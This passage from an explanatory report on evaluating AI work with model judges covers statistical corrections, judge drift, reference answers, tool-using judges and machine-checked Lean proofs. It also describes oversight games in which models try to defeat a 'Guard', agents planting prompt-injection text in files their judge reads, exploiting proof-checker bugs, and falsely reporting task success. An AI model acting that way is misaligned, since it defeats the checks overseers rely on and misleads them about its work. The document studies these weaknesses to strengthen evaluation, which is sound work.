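Arawjo also shows what can happen without a correction. Trained raters had scored 860 student essays on four topics, and their scores were about the same for each topic. A panel of six models graded the same essays, and its agreement with the raters reached a level conventionally called "substantial". But the panel scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low. A standard test on its raw scores found a highly significant difference between the topics (p = 0.00019), although the raters' scores showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

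With 30 true labels per topic, the corrected analysis also showed no difference, and each set of 30 labels was as informative as about 47. When Arawjo redrew the labelled essays 300 times, the corrected method produced a false finding in 3.7% of the draws, the same rate as the 30 labels alone, while the raw scores produced one in every draw. For several common measures of agreement, Arawjo found that the risk of a false finding was greatest when agreement was nearly perfect. One likely reason is that a very consistent judge adds so little noise that even a tiny bias looks like a real effect.

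The correction can also make the estimate worse when labels are scarce, because the user has to estimate the best weight from those same labels. In *No Free Lunch*, Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) calculated that, for normally distributed data, the weighted estimate improves on the labels alone only if the judge's correlation with them is at least 1/√(*n* − 2), where *n* is the number of labels. With 27 labels the threshold is 0.2, which most usable judges would exceed. But if the threshold carries over roughly to pass-or-fail verdicts, a judge like the one in the exam would need over 80 labels before the correction helped.

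Subtracting a known bias from an evaluator's labels, such as a preference for long answers, can make them worse. Correcting for length works only if length has nothing to do with quality. *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) reports a test on machine-written summaries, where people rated the longer ones higher. After the effect of length was removed, the share of the best summaries recovered fell from 0.52 to 0.43.

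### Ways round the limit

The theorem doesn't apply when judging is much easier than doing, as it is for the county engineer who checks a cable network. A specialised evaluator trained on plentiful data could also be far more accurate than the agent it judges. Many companies use cheap, weaker models, which a leading model can judge with far fewer errors than those models make.

The user could also choose more carefully which tasks the experts label. A judge that is weaker than its subject overall may be stronger on some topics, and an estimate made topic by topic can use this. The gain was modest on the 57 topics of MMLU. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, it did not reach a factor of two on any topic. When those models judged GPT-4, one exceeded two on 6 topics and the other on 1.

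A more radical possibility is to reuse what is already known about the judge. If a user knows *p* and *q* exactly, no new labels are necessary, because the true score follows from the share of work the judge passes:

$$b = \frac{a + q - 1}{p + q - 1}$$

In the example this is (0.76 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.80. The formula dates from 1978, and epidemiologists use it to correct the results of imperfect medical tests. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends it for judges, with *p* and *q* estimated from labelled examples.

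Those two rates can mislead when they are measured on one subject and applied to another. *Variation in Verification* (2025) paired 15 models as subjects with 15 as evaluators. As the subjects became stronger, the evaluators accepted nearly all the correct answers but caught a smaller share of the wrong ones. Weak models contradict themselves and make other obvious errors, whereas a strong model that overlooks a case early on will reason consistently from there to a wrong answer. *Hard2Verify* (2025) found the same pattern on very difficult mathematics. Claude Sonnet 4, the weakest of the three evaluators it compared in detail, marked nearly everything as correct and could not identify errors in the stronger models' answers.

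Suppose the judge's catch rate is 0.6 on last year's agent but 0.5 on a new one with the same true score of 0.8. The judge passes 78% of the new agent's work, and the formula, still using 0.6, adjusts this to 84%. The correction makes the score less accurate, moving it from 2 points too low to more than 4 points too high.

The error grows as the judge gets weaker, because the formula divides by *p* + *q* − 1, which approaches zero for a judge that can't tell good from bad. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) examines this weakness and warns that a calibration shared between models can bias the comparison between them. Prediction-powered inference avoids the problem by measuring the judge's bias separately for each model, so it needs new labels for each one.

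### The shelf life of a judge

Since a judge's error rates depend on the model it judges, a good judge may become a poor one without changing. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* for specialised evaluators, which are models with extra training in judging. They divided the nine models being judged into an older, weaker group, which solved 17 to 26% of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and a newer, stronger group, which solved 42 to 50%. A judge saw two answers from the same model, one right and one wrong, and had to pick the right one.

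Singh and colleagues trained judges from three base models with three training methods, using only older models' answers. All nine judges did 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points worse on newer models' answers. Part of this drop may be because stronger models' mistakes are harder for any judge to spot. To isolate the effect of outdated training, they trained other judges on the newer answers. These judges did 0.3 to 7.6 points better than the outdated ones on the newer answers, and ranged from 3.3 points worse to slightly better on the older answers. Continuing to train an outdated judge on newer answers also recovered much of what it had lost.

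New questions caused an even larger drop. Nearly all the judges did worse on questions they had not seen in training, by up to 10.2 points, even though the answers to the familiar questions were also new to them. A judge may partly remember the solution to a question it has seen before, so its accuracy on familiar questions probably overstates its ability. Anyone who plans to get around the theorem with a specialised evaluator has to allow for both effects, because new agents usually come with new tasks.

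The experiment used models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, released in 2024 and early 2025, and the gap between the two groups was fairly small. The results don't show how quickly a judge built on a current model would go out of date.

### When the subject argues its case

So far the subject's errors have been honest ones. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied how a judge copes with a gap in capability when the other side is trying to win. They treat oversight as a game between a "Guard", which oversees, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the oversight. Every model plays both roles against the others and receives a separate Elo rating for each. Elo is the system chess players use, in which the difference between two ratings predicts the result:

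$$P(\text{Guard wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_H - E_G)/400}}$$

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent should win about one game in eleven. Engels and colleagues compared these ratings with each model's general Elo, which comes from a public site where people vote on chatbots' answers. The comparison shows how much better a model gets at overseeing, or at evading oversight, as its general capability increases.

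In one of the games, debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge reads the transcript and picks an answer. If the question is about a text, the judge can't see the text. On most of the question sets, more capable models were better judges but no better at winning debates. This suggests that more capability helps the overseer more than the debaters, which is encouraging.

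Engels and colleagues estimate a much less encouraging success rate of 51.7% at a gap of 400 points in general Elo, even with the best arrangement of intermediate overseers. A coin toss would be right 50% of the time. If 51.7% were a single judge's accuracy on claims of which half are true, with errors equally likely in both directions, then adding unlimited verdicts from that judge to 1,000 true labels would help about as much as adding one more true label.

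This estimate for a 400-point gap is an extrapolation, since the weakest and strongest models in the study were only 274 points apart. Each question set contributed only 20 questions, and the models date from early 2025 or before. The direction of the result fits the theorem, but the figure is too uncertain to use as a forecast for a current judge and agent.

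## Giving the evaluator what it lacks: reference answers, tools and proofs

The limit of two on the value of true labels applies only while the judge is no more accurate than its subject. A user can make the judge more accurate without a stronger model by giving it something that makes the particular task easier, such as the correct answer, the documents the work depends on, or a browser. The user can also require the subject to supply a proof that a simple program can check. In the formula for the catch rate, these aids raise *a*, the chance that the evaluator would find the fault if it looked properly. They don't ensure that it looks properly, and each adds a new source of possible error.

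### Reference answers

A reference answer is a known correct solution that the judge compares with the subject's. In *No Free Labels*, Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025) measured how much a reference answer helps. They collected 1,200 answers from six models to 200 questions in mathematics, reasoning and finance. Three analysts with finance degrees labelled each answer, and the researchers dropped the 13% on which the analysts reached no clear verdict. Five of the models then judged the answers, and the researchers sorted the results by whether the judge could answer the question itself.

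They report agreement with the analysts as Cohen's kappa, which allows for the agreement that two graders would reach by chance:

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{1 - p_o}{1 - p_e}$$

Here *p*ₒ is the share of cases on which the graders agree, and *p*ₑ is the share on which they would agree if their verdicts were unrelated. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The judge in the earlier example agreed with the experts on 80% of tasks, but unrelated verdicts with the same pass rates would have agreed on 65.6%, so its kappa is only 0.42.

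For GPT-4o, grading one answer at a time, the results were:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Kappa on questions it could answer | Kappa on questions it could not |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.46 | 0.21 |
| Its own answer | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| A human-written answer | 0.59 | 0.67 |

The figures in the last column are uncertain by about 0.12 either way, but the improvement from 0.21 to 0.67 is far larger. Without a reference, GPT-4o's kappa over all the questions was 0.48, which hides how badly it did on the questions that were too hard for it. Those are the questions on which a stronger subject is likely to differ from its judge.

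GPT-4o's own answers were almost useless as references on the questions it could not answer, where it most needed help. When it had to pick the better of two answers, using its own answer as a reference raised its kappa from 0.51 to 0.78 on questions it could answer. On the others, its kappa was 0.14 with the reference and 0.28 without it. A judge that uses its own wrong answer as a reference has the same problem as the examiner with the faulty key, who took marks away from the better subjects.

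Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, still recommend this method, but as a way to help users choose a judge. Across 11 judges and 21 tasks, giving judges their own answers as references raised the correlation between answering well and judging well by 0.35 on average, so a user can choose a judge by its test scores. But this is a drawback when the system being judged is stronger than the judge, because it ties the verdicts more closely to the ability the judge lacks.

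Good references can make up for much of an evaluator's missing ability. With human-written references, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B reached a kappa of 0.63, compared with 0.52 for GPT-4o working from its own answers. When the judges compared two answers, however, GPT-4o did better, scoring 0.64 to Qwen's 0.56. An evaluator also needs some skill to use a reference. Simple measures that picked whichever answer most resembled the reference reached a kappa of at most 0.38, while the worst model judge reached 0.50 and the best 0.87.

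### When the reference is wrong

An evaluator that uses a reference answer has to trust it, and many references are unreliable. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning references in MT-Bench, which GPT-4 had written, and found 15 of them wrong or inconsistent. One question asks for the area of the triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). The area is 3, but GPT-4 dropped a minus sign, got 0, and concluded that the three points lay on a line. If all 15 faulty references led to wrong final answers, a judge that followed them would give a score of 62.5% to a model that answered every question correctly.

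To measure the damage, the researchers edited good references so that they looked much the same but gave the wrong answer. On questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with human-written references, 0.46 with none and 0.21 with the altered ones. A random reference from another question did no harm (0.50), presumably because judges can detect that it is irrelevant. Judges occasionally identified an altered reference as wrong and disregarded it, but they usually rejected the correct answer.

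References also take time to produce. Each of the 160 new finance questions took about an hour to create. A faster method is to have a model write the references and experts check them. References that GPT-4o wrote and people confirmed gave a kappa of 0.61, which did not differ significantly from the 0.69 for human-written ones. However, this works only for questions that some model can already answer, so an expert still has to answer the hardest ones.

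Small models can do a lot of routine marking when they are given the correct answers. *SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) tested 16 models with 14 billion parameters or fewer on eight sets of questions with known answers. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and another model's solution. The best judge, Phi-4, gave the right verdict 89.55% of the time with ten tokens of output. On mathematics, most of the judges that could either give a quick verdict or reason at length did better with quick verdicts.

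The study didn't test the judges without references, so it can't show how much the references contributed to that figure. A judge could also have high accuracy while catching few wrong answers, because one of the two models being judged solved 95% of the problems in a school mathematics test. Skill at this task may not carry over to other kinds of judging, since Phi-4 came ninth of the 16 at scoring whole conversations.

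### Debate

Several judges who argue about the work might find a fault that one judge cannot. Laddha and colleagues tried this with groups of three. Each judge gave a verdict, then read and criticised the others' reasons and revised its own, for up to five rounds. If they never agreed, the majority decided.

Every debating group did worse than its strongest member alone. Three copies of Qwen3-4B scored 87.04%, 0.77 points below a single copy, and the best group of different models scored 3.29 points below its best judge. Voting without discussion did not lower scores, but the best panel gained only 0.06 points. Laddha and colleagues suggest that a right-or-wrong verdict gives the judges little to discuss, so a judge that is confidently wrong can persuade one that was right. They tested only one form of debate and cite earlier work in which debate helped with open-ended text.

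You and colleagues describe other ways to arrange such a group. Evaluators can work in sequence, with one collecting evidence that the next one scores. This makes a verdict easy to trace, but an early mistake limits everything that follows. They can also assess separate aspects of the work without conferring, which keeps their judgements independent until a fixed rule combines them. If they do confer, the rule for ending the discussion matters, because evaluators may agree too soon and drop an objection that only one raised.

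Debate is more likely to help when the debaters know something the judge doesn't, as in the oversight games where the text was hidden from the judge. The judge then has to trust that the debater defending the true answer will usually argue better. In a group of judges who have all read the same text, no one has extra information to share.

### Showing the judge what the work had to respect

The information a judge lacks often already exists, but the judge hasn't been given it. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) compared "blind" judges, which saw only a piece of work, with the same judges when they also saw the material the work had to be consistent with. That material could be a news article, a set of instructions, or passages an assistant had retrieved before answering.

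In one of their cases, a user asked what it costs on average to add a second floor to a house. The assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they didn't contain the cost. A judge given only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three attempts. When it was also given the passages, it pointed out that one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

No amount of skill would have revealed this error from the reply alone. The same sentence would have been correct if the passages had been silent about cost, and a blind judge has the same text in front of it in both situations. If such a reply is correct in a share *π* of the cases where it appears, and the judge has no other clue, its accuracy can't exceed

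$$\max(\pi,\; 1-\pi)$$

When *π* = 0.7, the best strategy is to pass every reply and be wrong 30% of the time. In practice, a judge also has some clues from its training, but these didn't help much in the experiments.

Kumar and colleagues tested three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on 1,100 claims that people had checked against documents. The study measured balanced accuracy, the average of the acceptance rate and the catch rate, on which guessing scores 0.5. The judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the documents and between 0.775 and 0.795 with them. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but without the documents it scored far lower than the cheapest judge did with them.

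A blind judge can catch as many errors as one that sees the source, but reject far more correct work. On summaries of news articles, the blind judge caught 93% of the faulty sentences but also rejected 80% of the correct ones. When it was given the article, it rejected only 31% of the correct sentences, and its catch rate fell slightly. A developer who looked only at the catch rate would have concluded that the article made the judge worse.

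### References and sources together

Many evaluators already have a reference answer for each task, but showing the judge that answer instead of the source failed on the news summaries. Balanced accuracy was 0.769 with the article, 0.552 with a good human-written summary, and 0.618 with both. Given both texts, the judge rejected 70% of the correct sentences, apparently because it treated anything missing from the human-written summary as unsupported.

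On questions with a single correct answer, the reference answer raised balanced accuracy from 0.645 with neither aid to 0.919, while the background material raised it to 0.852. This agrees with Krumdick and colleagues, whose questions also had definite answers. The hall committee could therefore give its judge the correct total for a month's hire charges, but showing it another village's booking application as the model answer would be risky, because the judge might fail a good design for being different.

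Kumar and colleagues also varied how much of the source the judge received. In one test, a judge given only the three sentences closest to each claim, about 11% of the source, kept 98% of its ability to find errors but made somewhat more false accusations. Adding ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors it found by no more than 5 percentage points. When given the wrong document, the judge made 20.9 false accusations per correct answer, compared with 12.4 with no document and 7.5 with the right one. Numbering the sentences of the source and requiring the judge to cite one for every complaint reduced false accusations by about a seventh.

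Leaving out the source does more harm when an agent acts on the judge's complaints. In one experiment, models had written responses to detailed instructions, and a program could check every requirement. The responses initially met 84% of the requirements. After one round of revision based on complaints from a judge that had seen the responses but not the instructions, they met 70%. When the models were asked to revise without any complaints, the responses met 87%. The judge's complaints led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that had been met. On a smaller set, each of two further rounds of this feedback made the responses worse.

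A judge that was also given the instructions brought the figure to 88%, hardly better than simply asking for a revision. On arithmetic problems, Gemini's criticisms reduced the share of correct solutions from 88% to 86% even when it had been given the problem, whereas Claude Haiku's raised it. So a judge sometimes needs the source, but it must also be able to use it.

The study comes from a company, Hosho. Kumar and colleagues wrote down their theory's predictions before the experiments. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 50 went in the expected direction, but only 32 met the thresholds they had set. The comparison with and without documents uses human labels and is more secure than the theory.

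A user who gives the judge a source has to trust that it is true, complete and relevant. If a research agent chooses three passages and the judge checks the agent's answer against only those three, the judge can establish that the answer matches them, but not that a fourth passage contradicted them or that the passage the agent relied on most was ten years out of date.

### Evaluators that can look for themselves

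Nobody can hand a judge every fact in advance, particularly about what a program will do. A judge with tools can collect some of the evidence on its own. You and colleagues describe its work as a loop, which in simplified form is

$$E_{t+1} = E_t \cup \{(\text{action}_t,\ \text{observation}_t)\}, \qquad \text{verdict} = V(E_T)$$

Here *E*ₜ is the evidence the judge has after *t* steps. At each step, the judge uses this evidence to choose an action, then adds what the tool returns to the evidence. After *T* steps it bases its verdict on all the evidence. A judge that only reads has to decide from *E*₀, the material it began with.

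In the hall example, *E*₀ contains the code and the agent's summary. A judge that knows nothing about the storage library can still settle the question by making a test booking and checking it from a second browser, so the tool makes up for knowledge the judge lacks.

Judges differ in how they decide which tool to use. Some follow a fixed rule, such as running code whenever the answer is a program. Others search only when the evidence seems insufficient, or let one result determine the next check. The most active ones create new evidence by running their own tests or operating the application. Running code and searching were the most common abilities among the 34 tool-using judges that You and colleagues examined. Operating a computer as a person would, which the hall committee needs its judge to do, was much rarer.

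Published scores don't show a general advantage for judges of this type, which include judges that split the work among several models. You et al. compared five judges of this type with three ordinary reasoning judges on the same tests, mostly using models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. TIR-Judge, which runs code, scored 83.7% on one test, where the best ordinary judge scored 73.9%. On another test, TIR-Judge scored 66.7%, a point below the best ordinary judge, and the other four of the five scored between 45% and 52%, about the same as guessing.

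These tests don't fairly measure the value of gathering evidence, though, because the judge is choosing between two finished pieces of text and usually has no application to open or database to inspect. The results do suggest that tools add little when the evidence is already in the text. The experiments with blind judges better support using tools to evaluate agents, because they show how much depends on evidence that is missing from the text.

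Tools also give a judge new ways to go wrong. It may test the wrong feature, find a weak source or misread a result, and the record of its checks will still make the verdict look well supported. A file or web page may contain text that the judge mistakes for an instruction, an attack known as prompt injection. A coding agent writes many of the files its judge will open, so it could leave such text there. The judge can also change what it is examining. For example, if it makes a test booking for Thursday at seven and nobody deletes it, the choir can't book that time.

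Even sound observations cover only the cases the judge tried. A judge can use two browsers to show that an application accepts a double booking, but it can't show that the application never will, even if the application passes a thousand tests.

### Proofs

A proof covers every case at once, and the subject can supply it. In a proof assistant such as Lean, people or models write mathematical statements and proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check. A small program called the kernel checks each step against a fixed set of rules. One rule allows *B* to be inferred from *A* and "*A* implies *B*". The kernel can check a step without any explanation of why the prover took it or how anyone could have thought of it, so a brilliant proof takes no more work to check than a dull one of the same length.

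This is the most extreme form of the gap between finding an answer and checking it. A correct kernel rejects every invalid proof, however capable the prover is, whereas a judge tends to catch a smaller share of errors as the system it judges gets stronger.

On 20 November 2026 the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the function that encodes the prime numbers. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge found it working with the AI model Claude and published it as Lean code without a paper. The code was 17 million lines long, so a person reading one line per second, day and night, would need more than six months to read it.

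Volunteers verified the proof in about a day. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), dozens of people compiled the code and obtained the same exported proof. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted it. These programs worked on an inert copy, so malicious code in the original could not interfere. Two separate tools also confirmed that the theorem at the end of the 17 million lines was the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library. Experts in number theory had vetted that wording.

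### Did anyone prove what they meant to?

The experts' work on the wording was essential, because a kernel confirms only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Suppose the hall committee asks for a proof that no two bookings can clash, and the agent proves this:

$$\text{for every browser } k \text{ and all } x \neq y \text{ in } \mathrm{store}(k):\quad \mathrm{hour}(x) \neq \mathrm{hour}(y)$$

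The theorem is true and its proof may be flawless, but it covers only bookings stored in the same browser. The choir and the chess club used different browsers, and the committee wanted a statement about all bookings together. Someone who understands both the notation and the application's purpose has to notice the difference.

Some of the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code that didn't match their theorems. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, warns that AI-written Lean code needs several tests before anyone relies on it. A passage from the post, quoted by theHigherGeometer (2026) on Mastodon, counts 290 theorems that came with Lean code. In about 38 of these cases, the code didn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since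 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper.

OpenAI never claimed that the code covered the main results, so this wasn't deception, and the papers may well be right. But a reader who saw that a paper came with Lean code that compiled could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the code proved the main results, even though the kernel would have checked the code correctly.

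Even a complete proof can answer the wrong question if the problem was vague. According to a passage quoted in the Zulip Chat Archive (2026), a record of discussions among Lean's users, many entries in a database of open problems are open to misinterpretation, so an expert still has to decide whether a verified proof addresses the intended meaning.

For an evaluation that many agents will take, people can do this work in advance. Epoch AI has a benchmark of 68 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026, and has published a Lean statement for each. Once experts are satisfied with those statements, a kernel can check any number of attempts, even by agents that are better mathematicians than anyone who wrote the test.

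### Trusting the checker

The kernel is itself a program and can have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one, since fixed, that let a bogus short proof of the theorem appear as checked. Lean's creator, de Moura, writes in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (2026) that AI agents have become very good at finding such weaknesses. An agent under pressure to deliver a proof might therefore look for a bug instead, though Breitner reports in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that he has not yet seen an agent try this without being asked.

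Lean's developers responded by adding more checkers, since a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each one. One checker, con-leche, comes with a mathematical proof that it can't accept a contradiction, provided that ordinary set theory is consistent. Claude wrote both the checker and this proof under Breitner's close supervision, and Lean's official kernel checked the proof. The software that turns con-leche into a running program could still have faults, so Breitner used AI to produce a second version, con-ron, in another programming language. The same fault is very unlikely to affect both versions.

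Claude thus helped to write both the proof of the Riemann hypothesis and con-leche, one of the programs that checked it. This would be a serious weakness if con-leche had been the only checker. But the official kernel and several independent programs also accepted the proof, so confidence in it doesn't depend on Claude having done both jobs honestly.

Most of what agents do can't be proved correct. The committee could ask for a proof about double bookings, but not for a proof that elderly members will find the calendar easy to use. To assess ease of use, the committee needs people or a judge, perhaps with some of the other aids.

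| Aid | What it supplies | What it leaves unchecked | Tasks that allow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference answer | A correct result for comparison | Whether the reference is right, and whether the subject reached a matching answer by sound reasoning | Questions with one correct answer |
| Source material | The facts or instructions the work had to respect | Whether the source is true, complete and relevant | Summaries, answers drawn from documents, work to a written specification |
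| Tools | Observations of what the work does, and facts from outside it | Cases the judge didn't try, and whether it read the results correctly | Software, web tasks, claims that a search can confirm |
| Debate | Objections, and information that only the debaters have | Whether the more persuasive side is right | Disputed questions where the debaters know more than the judge; in *SLMJURY* it lowered accuracy on right-or-wrong verdicts |
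| Machine-checked proof | A check of every step, for all cases at once | Whether the formal statement expresses what people meant, and whether the checker is sound | Mathematics, and properties of software that someone can state exactly |

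## Measuring the evaluator against known answers

Reference answers, documents and tools improve an evaluator's chances of finding a fault, but a user who supplies them still doesn't know how often it succeeds. To find out, the user has to give it work whose correct verdict they already know, and count its mistakes. The steps are:

1. Collect work of the kind the evaluator will judge, and have experts give the correct verdict on each piece.
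2. Make sure the collection contains enough bad work.
3. Compute the acceptance rate and the catch rate separately.
4. Allow for the agreement that would arise by chance.
5. Repeat the test with a different order, layout and wording.
6. State how uncertain the results are.

### Enough bad work, of the right kind

If 10% of an agent's work is bad, a random sample of 200 pieces contains about 20 bad ones. A judge that catches 5 of those 20 could have a true catch rate anywhere from about 11% to 47%. For larger samples, the 95% margin of error of a rate *q* measured on *n* cases is roughly

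$$1.96\,\sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

With 100 known-bad cases, a measured catch rate of 25% still has a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way, and halving that margin would take 400 cases. The user therefore has to look for bad work deliberately, for example among complaints and earlier rejections. Adding these cases doesn't distort the catch rate, which is calculated only from bad work, or the corresponding rate for good work, but it changes overall agreement, which combines the two.

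The bad cases also have to resemble those the judge will be used on. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested five judge models on agents that had reported success without completing the task. It measured the chance that a judge ranks a genuine success above a false one, so guessing would score 0.5. On one benchmark, no combination of judge and prompt scored above 0.65. The judges rated agents that admitted failure as more suspect than agents that falsely reported success. Testing a judge only on admitted failures would therefore overstate its ability to catch false reports of success.

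One way to get a balanced collection is to pair each correct program with a buggy version of it, as *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) does. A judge that habitually approves or rejects code can't do well on such pairs. The judges in that study systematically rejected correct code, so not every judge is too lenient.

False alarms matter most where bad work is rare. MagicSchool, an educational AI company, runs 21 evaluators on its live product, and *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) reports that a false-alarm rate of 1% can overwhelm the analysts who review the alarms. If 10 of 10,000 conversations are bad, for instance, that rate produces about 100 false alarms and at most 10 real ones. MagicSchool made its evaluators less sensitive and used a pool of severe failures to check that they still caught the worst cases.

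### Agreeing 89% of the time

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models as judges of feedback on 366 buggy programs by high-school students. The feedback, written by the judges themselves and other models, tells a student what is wrong with a line of code and how to fix it. Experts labelled all the feedback from six of the models, spending an estimated 200 hours on five of them. About 7.5% of the feedback was invalid, because the suggestion was wrong or it described code that the student hadn't written.

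Most of the judges accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest catch rate, 53.5%, but also the lowest acceptance rate, 83.8%. More than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14 judges.

Suppose a judge with an acceptance rate of 96% and a catch rate of 25% evaluates 1,000 pieces of work, of which 90% are good:

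| | Judge passes | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good work | 864 | 36 | 900 |
| Bad work | 75 | 25 | 100 |
| Total | 939 | 61 | 1,000 |

The judge agrees with the truth on 889 pieces, or 89%, yet it passes three quarters of the bad work. A script that passed everything would agree 90% of the time. A pass from this judge lowers the chance that a piece is bad from 10% to only 8%, and more than half of its rejections are mistakes. The theorem on label savings implies that its verdicts could make each expert label worth at most 1.07 labels.

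Laddha and colleagues also found that their three best small judges leaned towards accepting answers. Accepting a wrong answer accounted for 60 to 65% of their errors. That percentage depends on how many wrong answers the test contained, so it doesn't measure the share of wrong answers the judges caught, and a user can't apply it to other work.

Jain and colleagues found that voting among 14 judges still missed most of the invalid feedback. A majority vote caught 19.2% of it. When any four judges could veto a piece, the catch rate rose to 30.9%, with an acceptance rate of 95.5%. The researchers needed the expert labels to find that four was the best number.

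### How much of the agreement is chance?

Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, makes the weakness visible. The judge in the table passes 93.9% of the work, and 90% of the work is good. Unrelated verdicts with the same totals would agree with the truth 0.9 × 0.939 + 0.1 × 0.061 = 85.1% of the time, so

$$\kappa = \frac{0.889 - 0.851}{1 - 0.851} \approx 0.25$$

The script that passes everything has a kappa of 0. A weakness of kappa is that it changes with the mix of cases. If only 1% of the work were bad, the same judge would agree with the truth 95% of the time and its kappa would fall to 0.08, although its acceptance and catch rates hadn't changed. Kappa is useful for spotting when a high agreement figure is misleading, but a user still needs the two rates.

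Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared raw agreement with kappa for 21 judges on three benchmarks, using about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, the judges agreed with human experts on 79 to 85% of comparisons, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. Chance agreement, the paper's explanation for this gap, accounts for only part of it. The paper excludes comparisons that people called a tie from its raw figures but includes them in its kappas. With three possible verdicts and chance agreement of about a third, as the paper assumes, 85% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.78, so the judges' handling of ties must account for much of the gap. On RewardBench, where one answer is always better, the average gap was about 10 points, compared with 39 on MT-Bench.

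Results from Norman and colleagues give a good reason to test a judge on the user's own kind of work. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but 20th on JudgeBench, whose questions have objectively correct answers. Its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.47 on MT-Bench and 0.28 on JudgeBench. The MT-Bench scores were so close together that the ranks mean little. Norman and colleagues recommend using at least two benchmarks, one based on preferences and one with objectively correct answers.

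### Changing what shouldn't matter

A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Norman and colleagues showed each judge the same pairs of answers several times and in both orders. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical verdicts on repeated runs, with a reliability of 0.992 out of 1. But on MT-Bench it favoured the answer in one position in about 69% of comparisons. Swapping the answers changed its verdict on 19% of the MT-Bench pairs and 37% of the JudgeBench pairs, compared with 4% and 2% for Claude Opus 4.6.

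Stability on repeated runs is weak evidence here that the models judge well, because the researchers had set them to respond with as little randomness as possible, and even a judge that always chose the first answer would be perfectly stable. The researchers also switched off or limited the models' reasoning, so the same judges may behave differently in normal use. Preference for longer answers, a well-known problem in older judges, had almost disappeared, at least with the single prompt they used.

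When a judge evaluates one piece of work at a time, the user can vary the layout, wording and length, since there is no order to swap. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026) describes a free tool from the research organisation RAND that automates this. The tool starts from work with a known verdict and has a model write new versions. Some keep the meaning, so the verdict should stay the same, while others deliberately break a rule, so the verdict should change. The tool also sends unchanged copies to check whether the judge gives the same verdict again, and a person can review every new version before the test.

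For agents, the tool edits the log of a whole task. One model plans where to introduce a violation, and another rewrites the agent's messages to match. Human reviewers still had to correct 14 of the 16 logs. Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of the 16 planted violations, while the other three judges missed 2 each. Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the most false alarms, flagging 4 of 16 logs that the tool had edited to follow the rules. With so few logs, the true miss rate could be from about 14% to 56% for Claude and 4% to 36% for the others, so the test can't establish which judge is best.

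Dev and colleagues conclude that changes in layout affect judges' scores more than changes in wording do. On ten student essays, the four judges gave the expected score 35 to 53% of the time after a change of layout, compared with 60% after a paraphrase. But they gave the expected score only 37.5% of the time on unchanged copies of the essays, so the layout may not have caused the errors. Anyone running such a test should first measure how often the verdict is wrong or changes when the work stays the same.

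### From the pass rate to the true score

For the judge in the table, the epidemiologists' correction recovers the true score from the pass rate:

$$b = \frac{0.939 - 0.75}{0.21} = 0.90$$

where 0.75 is the share of bad work the judge passes, and 0.21 is the acceptance rate plus the catch rate minus one. If the observed pass rate is off by two points, the answer moves by almost ten (0.02 / 0.21 = 0.095). Sampling error alone can be that large with 550 verdicts.

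More verdicts would reduce this error, but not the uncertainty about the judge's catch and acceptance rates. If the true catch rate is 25% but the test puts it 8.5 points too high or too low, the corrected score would be 93% or 83%, respectively. An equal error in the acceptance rate would affect the score roughly nine times as much, because there is nine times as much good work as bad. With 100 good and 100 bad test cases, the corrected score has a margin of error of about 17 points, however many verdicts the user collects.

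*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* suggests labelling about ten good and ten bad cases first, then using the results to decide how to divide the remaining labels. For this judge, the best division is about four good cases for each bad one, which reduces the margin to between 14 and 15 points. The mix of cases that best corrects the score is therefore different from the mix that best measures the catch rate. An expert who ignored the judge and labelled 200 randomly chosen pieces would know the score to within about 4 points. In the paper's test on chatbot comparisons, none of the seven judges was accurate enough to improve on human labels alone, although one was accurate enough on an easier benchmark.

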